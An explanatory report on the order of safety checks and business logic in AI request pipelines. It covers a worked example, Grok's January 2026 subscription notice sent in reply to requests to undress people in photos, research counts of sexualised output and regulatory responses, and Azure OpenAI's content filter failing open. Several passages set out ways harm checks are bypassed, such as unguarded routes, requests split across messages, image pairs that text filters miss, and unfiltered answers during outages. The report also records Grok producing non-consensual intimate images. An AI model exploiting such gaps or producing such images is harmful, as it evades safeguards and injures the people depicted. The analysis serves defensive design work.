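# Where Safety Checks Sit Relative to Business Logic in AI Request Pipelines

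## What a request passes through, and why the order of checks matters

A request pipeline is the sequence of software steps between a user's message to an AI system and the reply the user sees. One step is the model that writes the answer. Other steps identify the user, check whether their plan covers the feature and how much of their allowance remains, and choose which model should answer. Still others check the request, and later the answer, for harm. Many of these steps can either pass the request on or send a reply and end processing.

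A request therefore passes through two kinds of step. Business logic handles the commercial side of a service, including subscriptions, quotas, billing, model choice by cost, and advertising. A harm check is any step that classifies a request or an answer as harmful and can block or change the reply. Vendors usually sell it as a "content filter" or "guardrail". Two services can run the same checks in a different order and treat a dangerous request differently as a result. A user without a subscription gets a refusal if the harm check comes first, but an offer to subscribe if the payment check does.

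### The stages of a pipeline

AI services took this design from ordinary web software. In *ASP.NET Core Middleware*, Microsoft's guide to a widely used web framework, Anderson and Smith describe a row of components, each of which does some work and then may call the next. If a component doesn't call the next one, the later components never run. Anderson and Smith call this short-circuiting and say it is often desirable because it avoids unnecessary work. A plainer name is early exit, because the component sends the final reply itself. Developers choose the order of the components, which Anderson and Smith warn is "critical for security, performance, and functionality".

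When a user asks a chatbot for a picture, login first ties the request to an account. An entitlement check then decides whether that account may use the feature. A free account may pass login but stop at the entitlement check, where the user is invited to upgrade. Computer security has long kept these two steps separate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, defines "authenticate" as verifying an identity and "authorize" as granting access.

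A quota step then compares the account's use with its limits. Many companies do this in a gateway, a server between applications and model providers that applies keys, budgets, caching and harm checks. In LangWatch's gateway, a customer can set a spending cap to "block" or "warn". At the limit, a blocking budget rejects the request with HTTP error 402, which is an early exit, while a warning budget lets it through with a notice attached.

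After the quota check, the request may reach a cache of earlier answers, which lets the service reply to a repeated question without running a model. If the cache holds nothing suitable, a router chooses which model answers the request, often to save money.

In this arrangement, the harm check on the input runs only at this point. The model runs next, and then a harm check on the output. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* documents these last three steps for Amazon's model-hosting service. If the input check intervenes, the user gets a preset message and the service discards the model's work. If the input passes, the service checks the model's answer against the same configured policies, and can replace the answer with a preset message or mask sensitive information in it.

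The timing of the output check matters as much as its position. An asynchronous filter checks an answer for harm while it is already being sent to the user. If the answer is streamed, the filter can cut off the rest, but the user may already have read the beginning. Web developers face the same underlying constraint. Anderson and Smith caution that once a response has started, a component that tries to change its headers or status code causes an error.

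Billing and logging come last, and billing rules can show where the earlier checks sit. According to the May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service*, customers paid for a request that the content filter rejected, because the service had performed processing, but not for a failed login or a request over the rate limit. The login and rate-limit checks therefore stopped a request before that processing began, while a content filter rejection counted as part of it.

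Real pipelines leave out some of these stages and rearrange others. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the sequence in a popular gateway. The server checks the customer's key and budget, applies rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team, and passes the request to a router, which calls the model provider. After the server sends the reply, background tasks record the spending. The published sequence includes no harm check, although LiteLLM supports guardrails, so developers can't learn from this page where that check runs.

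### When order changes the reply

The order of checks affects the reply only when two checks would both act on the same request. For example, if an account that lacks a feature sends a harmful request for it, the user gets a refusal if the harm check runs first and a sales message if the entitlement check runs first. For most requests, the order makes no difference. A harmless request from a paying customer passes every check, a harmful request from the same customer is refused, and a harmless request from a free account gets the sales message. A precedence test is a request meant to trigger two checks at once, to see which one determines the reply.

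Order also matters when an earlier step changes what a later step receives. The standard example is *CWE-696*, "Incorrect Behavior Order", an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It describes a program that accepts a file path only if it begins with "/safe_dir/", then converts the path to its simplest form. An attacker can submit "/safe_dir/../", which passes the test and is then converted to "/", the root of the whole file system. Both steps work as written, but the program should convert the path before testing it.

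An AI gateway does similar conversions. Some model providers do not accept the web address of an image, so LiteLLM downloads the image and sends its contents instead. A text classifier that ran before this step could examine only the address. Similarly, when software trims a long conversation to save money, a harm check that runs before the trimming examines different text from one that runs after it.

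These two conditions produce three forms of the problem in AI systems. One is an early exit before the harm check. This may have happened in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered image requests with a subscription notice, and it may happen whenever a service sends a quota message. The user then gets what may be called a commercial reply, which is a reply about price, plan, quota or products to a request that a harm check would have flagged. Such a reply contains nothing dangerous, but the user receives no refusal and the operator keeps no record of the harm. An early exit from a cache differs because the user does receive an answer, which the service may have checked months ago under other rules or for another customer.

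Business logic can also set the harm check's strictness or choose the model that answers. Every step still runs in the intended order, but a commercial fact about the account has already determined how a later step behaves. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* release notes, teams can opt out of particular guardrails that otherwise apply to everyone. A router has a similar effect when it sends requests to a cheaper model that refuses less reliably. An outage can too, because LiteLLM's router moves to the next group of models when the first one fails. Running the harm check first would not fix such a setting, because the check would still take its strictness from the account.

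In the remaining form, some path through the software has no harm check. Web frameworks deliberately leave a similar gap for fixed files, such as logos. Anderson and Smith place the component that serves these files early in the pipeline and point out that it performs no authorization checks, so anything it serves is public. Duende Software's *Middleware Pipeline*, a guide from a maker of login software, recommends the same position, before login, to avoid unnecessary overhead. This is sensible for logos, but it exposes any confidential file that a developer puts in the same folder. Duende also warns that a wrong order can disable security features without an obvious error message. In an AI service, the unguarded path could be an older programming interface, a retry after an error or a feature that another team built.

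### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for a paid feature. Of these, 2% are harmful, and 60% come from accounts without the feature. The two properties are independent, so 120 requests are harmful and come from accounts without the feature. Suppose also that the harm check makes no mistakes and records every refusal, and that the entitlement check sends a sales message to anyone who lacks the feature.

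| | Entitlement check first | Harm check first |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier runs | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests refused and recorded | 80 | 200 |
| Harmful requests met with a sales message | 120 | 0 |
| Harmless requests met with a sales message | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| Requests that reach the model | 3,920 | 3,920 |

The same 3,920 harmless requests reach the model under either order, so putting the entitlement check first releases no harmful content. But the operator loses 120 refusals and 120 records, and tells 120 people who asked for something harmful that the feature is for sale. If one of them subscribes and asks again, the harm check will catch the second request, but nothing in the log will connect it to the first.

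Engineers have a strong reason to accept this. If the harm check goes first, the classifier runs 6,000 more times to find 120 more harmful requests, or 50 extra runs for each. Let *e* be the compute used by one entitlement check and *h* the compute used by one classifier run. Running the entitlement check first uses *e* + 0.4*h* per request on average, because 40% of requests go on to the classifier. Running the harm check first uses *h* + 0.98*e*. The first sum is smaller whenever *e* is less than 30*h*. An entitlement check that used twenty times as much compute as the classifier would still save compute by going first, because it turns away thirty times as many requests. In practice, the entitlement check also uses less compute than the classifier. LiteLLM looks up a customer's key in fast memory and queries the database only if the key is missing there, whereas many harm checks run a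 model.

Running lightweight checks first also helps prevent overload. If a service ran a compute-heavy classifier on every stranger's request before any login or rate limit, anyone could exhaust its computers. MITRE also treats this as an ordering error, under CWE-696. One of its examples is a program that reads a whole file into memory before checking whether the user may see it. Another is a server that enforced its query size limit too late, which allowed excessive processor use. The entry therefore supports putting lightweight checks first, as well as waiting until a request's final form is known before testing it.

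The example favors the entitlement-first order by assuming that harm and account type are independent. The log therefore contains 80 harmful requests out of 4,000, which matches the true rate of 2%. But people who intend abuse may well prefer free or throwaway accounts. If 180 of the 200 harmful requests came from accounts without the feature, the log would contain only 20 harmful requests out of 4,000, and the operator would estimate the rate at 0.5%, a quarter of the real figure.

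It favors the harm-first order in another respect, because it assumes the classifier makes no mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 98 harmless users when it ran first and about 39 when it ran second. Under the harm-first order, the other 59 would be wrongly accused of making a harmful request instead of receiving an accurate message about their plan.

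Between these extremes, the service could send the sales message at once and classify the request afterwards. Harmful requests would then be logged, but their senders would still get the sales message instead of a refusal. Classifying one in ten of the 6,000 would take 600 runs and find about 12 harmful requests, enough for a rough estimate of what the log is missing. The service could also run both checks in parallel and let the harm verdict take priority. This saves time, as it does when AWS evaluates its separate harm policies in parallel, but it still takes 10,000 classifier runs.

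### Failing open and failing closed

A classifier can be overloaded, unreachable or too slow, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when a check cannot run. The pipeline can fail open, which means letting the request through, or fail closed, which means refusing it. Azure OpenAI fails open when its content filter is down.

In the invented service, this choice has more serious effects than the order of the checks. If the harm check is down for all 10,000 requests and fails open, 80 harmful requests from entitled accounts reach the model, whichever check comes first. If it fails closed, no harmful requests get through, but 3,920 harmless requests from paying customers also fail. Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the classifier take down the service. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized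 modification of information, and "unauthorized denial of use."

The usual case for failing closed also comes from their tutorial. One of its eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. They credit this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review, illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

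The principle is based on which mistakes people notice. A faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse people it should admit, and somebody soon complains. If a mechanism that picks out what to exclude is faulty, it tends to let through things it should stop, which Saltzer and Schroeder say "may go unnoticed in normal use". An entitlement check grants permission, and a paying customer who is wrongly locked out will write to support the same day. Most harm checks exclude what they recognise as harmful and let everything else pass. By this argument, faults in a pipeline's commercial logic will tend to be reported and repaired while faults in its harm checks persist, even if the operator cares equally about both.

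Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the rule beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which is when a harm check is most likely to be missing. They also advise scepticism about any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, which applies directly to caches. Both principles concern who may reach stored information, so applying them to the content of a request is an analogy. Saltzer and Schroeder say that the principles are not absolute rules and serve best as warnings, and that a design that violates one deserves careful review.

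The CWE lists violations of both principles as named weaknesses and cites the 1975 tutorial for each. MITRE's *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", covers software that does not repeat its access check every time someone uses a resource. A narrower entry under it, improper protection of an alternate path, is the closest match for a route with no harm check. In one *CWE-638* example, a developer puts the check in the web page that users visit but not in the library file behind it, and an attacker requests the library file directly. MITRE advises developers to find every path to the sensitive resource and, if possible, force them all through a single interface that performs the check.

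MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", covers products that fail open, meaning that their design makes them fall back after an error to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", keeping the product working to reduce administration and support costs. In its example, a network switch normally sends each message only to the intended machine, but when an attacker floods its address table, it may start to broadcast every message to every machine. This keeps the network running but lets the attacker listen. MITRE adds that administrators of such products have, at the least, a false sense of security.

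Operators make a similar choice about money, and sometimes choose strictness. The LiteLLM release notes for *v1.101.0rc1* describe a setting named "fail_closed_budget_enforcement", which makes the gateway refuse a request in advance if its worst-case estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget. The setting deals with an uncertain price rather than a broken check, but it follows the same principle of refusing when in doubt.

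Failing open has recently become more prominent in general security guidance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used ranking of web application risks, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" in its current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The category ranks tenth of ten, groups 24 CWE entries and names failing open in its description. MITRE's list of its members, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, includes CWE-636 but not the entries on incorrect order and complete mediation. MITRE's pages for those two entries do not place them in any other category of the 2025 ranking. A team that audits an AI service against the OWASP list therefore has a clear prompt to ask what happens when the harm check is down, but no equally direct prompt to ask whether a sales message can arrive before the harm check has run.

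## Grok's subscription notice in reply to image requests, January 2026

On 9 January 2026, X users who asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph began to receive an invitation to subscribe. A pipeline that checks for payment before it checks for harm would send this reply, but so would several other designs. Journalists could see only the reply, so they could only infer the order of Grok's checks.

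### From free image editing to the restrictions of 14 January

Musk owns both xAI and X, and Grok has been part of X since December 2024. A user can tag the @Grok account in a public post, and Grok answers in the same thread. In late December 2025, xAI added image editing, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction and Grok would post the altered picture below it. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the image features were free on X at first, with daily limits.

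*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how image requests to Grok on X simplified an old form of abuse. To make a fake nude of a real person, someone previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, the photograph was often already posted, and a single public reply asking Grok to alter it was enough to get the image generated and published.

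Abusive requests soon arrived in large numbers. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected them for one hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok’d* breaks down 1,625 requests, of which 72% concerned images of women. Of those, 98% were sexualised. Requests about men were more often meant to humiliate, for instance through ethnic caricature. More than half of all requests repeated the same or similar phrases. CIR searched by keyword, so its figures describe the abusive requests, not Grok's use as a whole.

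X's safety team first responded officially on 3 January. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), the team blamed users for prompting Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, warned them of suspension and possible legal consequences, and announced no change to Grok. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve, until the end of 2026, documents about Grok (Tech Brew, 2026).

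The subscription notice appeared the next day. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* gives its wording: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." A second sentence invited the user to subscribe to unlock the features, which cost $8 a month. *Musk's AI bot Grok limits some image generation on X after backlash* (Sriram and Rooprai, 2026) reports that when a Reuters reporter asked Grok on X to edit a picture of himself to show him in a bikini, Grok did not make the image and replied that only paying subscribers could use the tool.

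Gold (2026) found in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* that the restriction applied only when a user tagged Grok in a public post. An "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X still worked for everyone, and Grok's separate website and app still made images for free. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirms that people without a subscription could edit images on X's desktop site, or by long-pressing a picture in the X app. Sriram and Rooprai add that users could still create sexualised images in the Grok tab inside X and then post them by hand. The notice therefore mainly affected images that Grok itself published in replies.

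On 14 January X's safety team announced restrictions based on the content of a request, in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that this applied to all users, "including paid subscribers". It also blocked the Grok account and "Grok in X" from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. The payment rule for the Grok account stayed in place.

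The Washington Times (2026) said a day later that, according to multiple reports, the new restrictions were not yet working. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok's website and app would make far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the research group was still finding images of people it suspected were minors.

### What the notice reveals about the order of checks

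At least four designs would have given the Reuters reporter the same reply:

- The entitlement check ran first and ended the request, so no harm check ran.
- A harm check ran first and passed the request, and the entitlement check then stopped it.
- A harm check flagged the request, but the software used the subscription notice for every image it declined to make.
- Grok's language model wrote the reply, following an instruction that image tools were for subscribers.

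The last of these is hard to rule out. 404 Media, Gold and Ars Technica all quote the same first sentence, which suggests a fixed message, but a language model can also repeat a sentence that its developers give it.

The second design deserves more attention than it got in January, because 404 Media reported that subscribers could still tag Grok under pictures of women and girls and receive sexualised versions. Their requests passed the entitlement check, so any harm check on that route could have blocked them, but often did not. If the reporter's request faced the same weak harm check, or none at all, the reporter would still have received the subscription notice even with the order of the checks reversed.

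X's own rules should have led to a stricter check. The legal publication Lawfare notes that they ban non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, even when computer-generated. A harm check that enforced these rules would have flagged much of what users were asking for. Reports about xAI's staffing make it plausible that it had no such check. Gold reports that three key members of xAI's safety team, including its head of product safety, left in the weeks before the controversy, and that Musk had complained in a meeting about the limits on Grok's image tool. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a press report that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

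The Reuters request was also an imperfect test, because the reporter used a picture of himself. X's rules forbid sexualising someone "without their consent", so a well-designed harm check might have let the request through. The test shows that Grok answered a common type of abusive request with a sales message, but not that a harm check would have stopped this request.

On 9 January, Grok had no announced content restriction that applied to the same requests as the payment rule, so the subscription notice could not show which check took priority. This could be tested only after 14 January, when a non-paying user's request for a bikini edit of another person broke both a payment rule and a content rule.

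Whatever the internal order of the checks, the notice had a worse effect than the sales message in the earlier worked example, where the harm check still blocks the request if the sender subscribes and asks again. On X on 9 January, a person who followed the link and paid could often get the image. Nothing in the notice indicated that the request was forbidden, and its instructions for getting the request fulfilled were correct.

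The free routes had a different fault. X applied the payment check only to public replies, so people using the edit button or the website never encountered it. CIR found that the Grok website required no login, bank card or proof of age. One of its staff used the site to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. Moving the harm check ahead of the payment check in public replies would not have affected these routes.

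### What researchers measured

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate a total of 3 million sexualised images, according to Eunews (2026). AI Forensics compared images from before and after the payment rule. Fontana and colleagues studied public conversations in February and March.

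| Measured by | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in Nolan | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images posted by @Grok | 85% of its images, about 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in Eunews | Weeks after the December launch | Sexualised images, estimated from a sample of 20,000 | About 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in a sample of 20,000 images by @Grok | About half |
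| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire, in images by @Grok | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok made it | 1,526 of 50,041, or 3.05% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate reached its total of 3 million sexualised images by scaling up a sample of 20,000 images. Even if every sampled image had been sexualised, each would have to represent 150 images to reach that total. The group also estimated the number of sexualised images of children, which Vergnolle puts at 23,000 or more. If the same multiplier applied to every image, that estimate rests on at most about 150 sampled images, and reclassifying ten of them would change it by at least 1,500. The estimate is good evidence that Grok produced many sexualised images of children, but their exact number is much less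 certain than the overall total.

Fontana and colleagues used a stricter definition and a longer procedure. After X declined their formal request for research access, they collected about 2 million public Grok conversations by repeatedly loading the page that lists Grok's replies. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041. An AI model that reads both text and pictures flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user seemed to request an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One of the researchers reviewed all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526.

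In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases lowers the rate to 2.94%. The researchers could not verify consent in the other cases either, though a request that refers to somebody else is more likely to lack it. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed substantially, but they sometimes disagreed over whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

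The falling percentages in the table, from 85% to 3%, do not show a trend because the studies used different definitions, and a stricter definition gives a lower rate even when nothing has changed on the platform. AI Forensics classified images by how they looked, so a picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit counts as "minimal attire". Fontana and colleagues would have excluded that picture because it shows no real person. They also counted conversations, and only those in which the user had explicitly asked for the intimate content.

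AI Forensics' two figures are the closest to a direct comparison, and the second is much lower than the first. Both are shares of Grok's output, so they don't give the number of abusive images. If total output also fell when X restricted the feature to subscribers, the number of abusive images fell by a larger proportion than their share did. Some of the abuse may also have moved to the edit button and the website, which AI Forensics' figures don't cover because it counted images in Grok's public replies.

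The payment rule removed free users from the public route but left subscribers' requests unchanged. It could have cut the share from half to below a tenth on its own only if free users had been making nearly all such images, which is rather unlikely. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose photographs users had sexualised, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which on X means paying. Her remarks and 404 Media's report both suggest that subscribers took part. It seems more likely that X had also begun to tighten Grok's content restrictions before it announced them on 14 January. AI Forensics likewise interprets the fall as a sign of new safeguards. Press attention and the threat of suspension may have discouraged some users as well.

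To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which requesters were subscribers. The payment rule did not apply to existing subscribers, so a fall in their abusive requests after 9 January would suggest another cause, such as a new filter or fear of punishment. If the fall came only from the loss of free users, that would suggest the payment rule was the cause. None of the published figures separate subscribers from free users.

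Fontana and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because their data begin on 19 February, after both sets of restrictions. They say they cannot tell whether abuse had risen or fallen. They also kept only conversations in which Grok made an image, so their 50,041 conversations exclude requests that drew the subscription notice or a refusal, and their 3.05% is not the rate at which Grok complied with abusive requests. The data do show that abusive images still appeared in public throughout the study period, after X had introduced both a payment rule and a content rule. On most days, they made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations.

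### Payment as a deterrent to abuse

X defended the payment rule as a safety measure, calling it an "extra layer of protection" in its 14 January statement (LexisNexis, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). According to ForkLog (2026), X reasoned that it could more easily hold abusers to account if only subscribers could make images through the Grok account. X also said it would report to law enforcement people who tried to obtain child sexual abuse material.

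CIR, which was otherwise highly critical of X, made a more detailed version of this argument. Subscribers have to provide billing information, so the platform can trace them, and banned users find it harder to return or to run several accounts at once. CIR acknowledged that X accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide the payer, but thought that having to pay this way would still deter casual abusers. It also said that charging for the tool without effective safeguards would simply make money from abuse.

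The British government rejected the payment rule on the day it appeared. In Nation.Cymru's *No 10* (2026), the Prime Minister's spokesman said that X had turned a feature for creating unlawful images into "a premium service" and called this insulting to victims. He also said the change proved X could move swiftly when it wanted to. A European Commission spokesperson said, according to Sriram and Rooprai, "paid subscription or non-paid subscription, we don't want to see such images". The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse images, said that limiting access was not good enough for a tool that should never have been able to make such images.

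Part of this disagreement is about what a safety measure is for. Downing Street and the Internet Watch Foundation wanted to stop the images from being made. X and CIR were discussing how to find and punish the people who request them, which happens only after Grok has made the image. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this logic was "reactive". He also doubted that identification would work, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. St. Clair objected that this approach puts the burden on victims to report the abuse and on the police to trace it.

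Evidence on whether anonymity was the main problem is mixed. CIR examined the twenty accounts with the most requests in its sample. Only six had joined X in 2025, and several were much older, so CIR's theory that people were creating new accounts to avoid accountability did not fit all of them. CIR also found at least a partial location for sixteen of the twenty without any billing data, although users can disguise their location. X could apparently have acted against many of these accounts before it charged anyone.

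The February and March data are a harder test of the argument, since they come from a period when only subscribers were supposed to be able to make images through the Grok account. If X enforced that rule, the 839 people behind Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases were all paying customers, and all of them made their requests in public. Being identifiable did not deter them. The 170 people with more than one confirmed case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth.

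These figures also suggest how much payment could help if X used it to enforce bans. The 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 cases. Had X banned each of them after their first case and kept them out, 687 cases would not have happened, or 45% of all those confirmed. The true number could be larger, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, and some people who appear in it once had probably made other requests. CIR's argument is strongest here, because a ban works better when returning requires a new payment method. But the platform must still detect the abuse and issue the ban, and an entitlement check does neither.

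An earlier Grok image tool had already shown that payment alone is a weak barrier to misuse. At launch, only X's paying subscribers could use it. According to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*, they still produced a flood of offensive images of politicians and celebrities, because the tool lacked most of the usual safety restrictions. Those images differed from the ones in January 2026, and there was no free version for comparison. Still, xAI had reason to expect that subscribers would misuse an image tool without other safeguards.

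The payment rule also blocked harmless requests, because it treated all requests from free accounts alike. Oh's count and AI Forensics' early sample suggest that between 15% and half of Grok's images were unobjectionable by their measures. CIR argued that a filter for common phrases could have quickly stopped much of the abuse, with little effect on other users, because so many of the requests were nearly identical.

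Such a filter would have needed constant revision. By February and March the requests were more varied. Of the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60.4% involved making clothing more revealing and 54.1% involved changing it to a sexualised outfit, while only 5.2% asked specifically for swimwear. X had restricted bikini edits by then, and users may have changed their wording in response, but this is a guess without earlier data. Many of the requests look harmless as text. In some, the user attached a picture of a person and a picture of a costume and asked Grok to combine them. A harm check limited to the text would miss these requests, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including every picture, before Grok publishes the result.

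### Ofcom, the European Commission and the EU ban

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect people in the UK from it. These duties include taking proportionate measures to keep users from seeing intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. A payment rule addresses these duties only indirectly, by reducing the number of people who can make such images. 404 Media noted that the images subscribers made remained visible to everyone.

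On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and stopped pursuing the separate duties to protect children from harmful content, after X fixed an age-check problem (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom made no finding on those duties and may return to them. The investigation was still open, and Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. If Ofcom provisionally concludes that X broke the law, X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

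The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It had not announced an outcome by early December, when Vergnolle described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the act at all. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. She also says the Commission should make clear that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please.

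Both laws apply unevenly to the routes that stayed free in January. CIR reads the Online Safety Act as covering an image tool like Grok only when it is part of a regulated service such as X, so the same picture could fall under the act on X but not on Grok's website. Tech Policy Press describes a similar limit in the Digital Services Act, which applies to Grok inside X but may not cover standalone nudification apps.

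A new EU ban on "nudifier" apps partly closes this gap, because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. The European Parliament announced in mid-January, during the Grok affair, that it would seek a ban, and its committees backed one on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, Eunews reports. The ban became part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment entered into force on 27 July with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

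*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

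Whether the EU ban covers a general-purpose tool such as Grok depends on the tool's safeguards. Negotiators agreed on the text in May, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers both systems built to create prohibited content and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A subscription requirement resembles neither, since it does not check the content of the request. A company that relied on one alone would probably struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures.

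The ban may still miss some of what happened in January. A bikini edit shows neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity in the ordinary sense, so it may fall outside the text. British law is wider. According to CIR, it criminalises sharing AI-generated images that expose breasts, buttocks or genitals, including through transparent clothing or underwear. The Commission may clarify the EU's position in its draft guidelines. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) that a public consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027.

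Enforcement has barely begun. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were stopping apps that make such images from spreading on their platforms. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that a day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

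## Azure OpenAI's content filter: answers sent unfiltered or filtered late

Microsoft documents how Azure OpenAI's content filter works, including what happens when the filter cannot run, whereas outsiders had to infer the order of Grok's checks from its replies. Companies use this cloud service to build applications on OpenAI's models. An application sends a request to the service, which returns the model's answer and data about how it processed the request. Microsoft runs the filter, but the company that built the application decides what to do with the results.

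### How the filter wraps the model

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a set of classifiers, AI models that sort text or images into categories. They examine both the prompt and the completion, which is the model's answer. The main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Optional classifiers look for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules and for known material such as song lyrics or published source code.

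Microsoft rates a text's severity by how it treats its subject. A personal account of self-harm is rated low if the writer is seeking professional help, a request for instructions is rated medium, and a text that explains methods of suicide is rated high. In one of Microsoft's code samples, the filter blocks medium and high severity and allows low. Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and answers, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off.

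The classifiers have limits even when they run normally. According to Microsoft's October 2024 *Content filtering* documentation, the four harm categories apply to the user's latest message in a conversation. A harmful request split across several messages could therefore look harmless in each one. Microsoft also trained and tested the text classifiers in only eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

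An application can determine the filter's decision from the response's HTTP status and its "finish_reason" field. A status of 200 means success, and 400 means that the server rejected the request. The "finish_reason" field records why the model stopped writing. It normally contains "stop" for a finished answer or "length" for one that reached its size limit.

| What happened | HTTP status | "finish_reason" | Text in the response |
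|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None | None |
| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | "content_filter" | Usually none, sometimes a part |
| The answer passed | 200 | "stop" or "length" | The answer |
| The filter did not run on the answer | 200 | "stop" or "length" | The answer |

A blocked prompt is hard to overlook because most programming tools turn a 400 status into an error that the application has to handle. A blocked answer, however, comes back with a success status, which can surprise developers. *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*, a 2024 post on the community site of Helicone, a maker of monitoring software for AI applications, describes a developer who expected a 400 error and received an ordinary response. Even so, an application that ignores "finish_reason" will usually show its user a blank space, and somebody will investigate. But the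 last two rows of the table are identical, so an application can't use the status, "finish_reason" or text to tell an answer that passed the filter from one the filter never examined.

### When the filter does not run

If Azure OpenAI's content filter is down or "otherwise unable to complete the operation in time", the request completes without filtering. This rule appeared in Microsoft's October 2024 documentation and was still in the *Content filtering overview* in April 2026.

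The only sign of the failure is an error in the response's field for filter results, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". After a normal check, this field can list the four categories, with a severity for each and a note of whether the filter blocked anything. Microsoft advises developers to check every response for the error.

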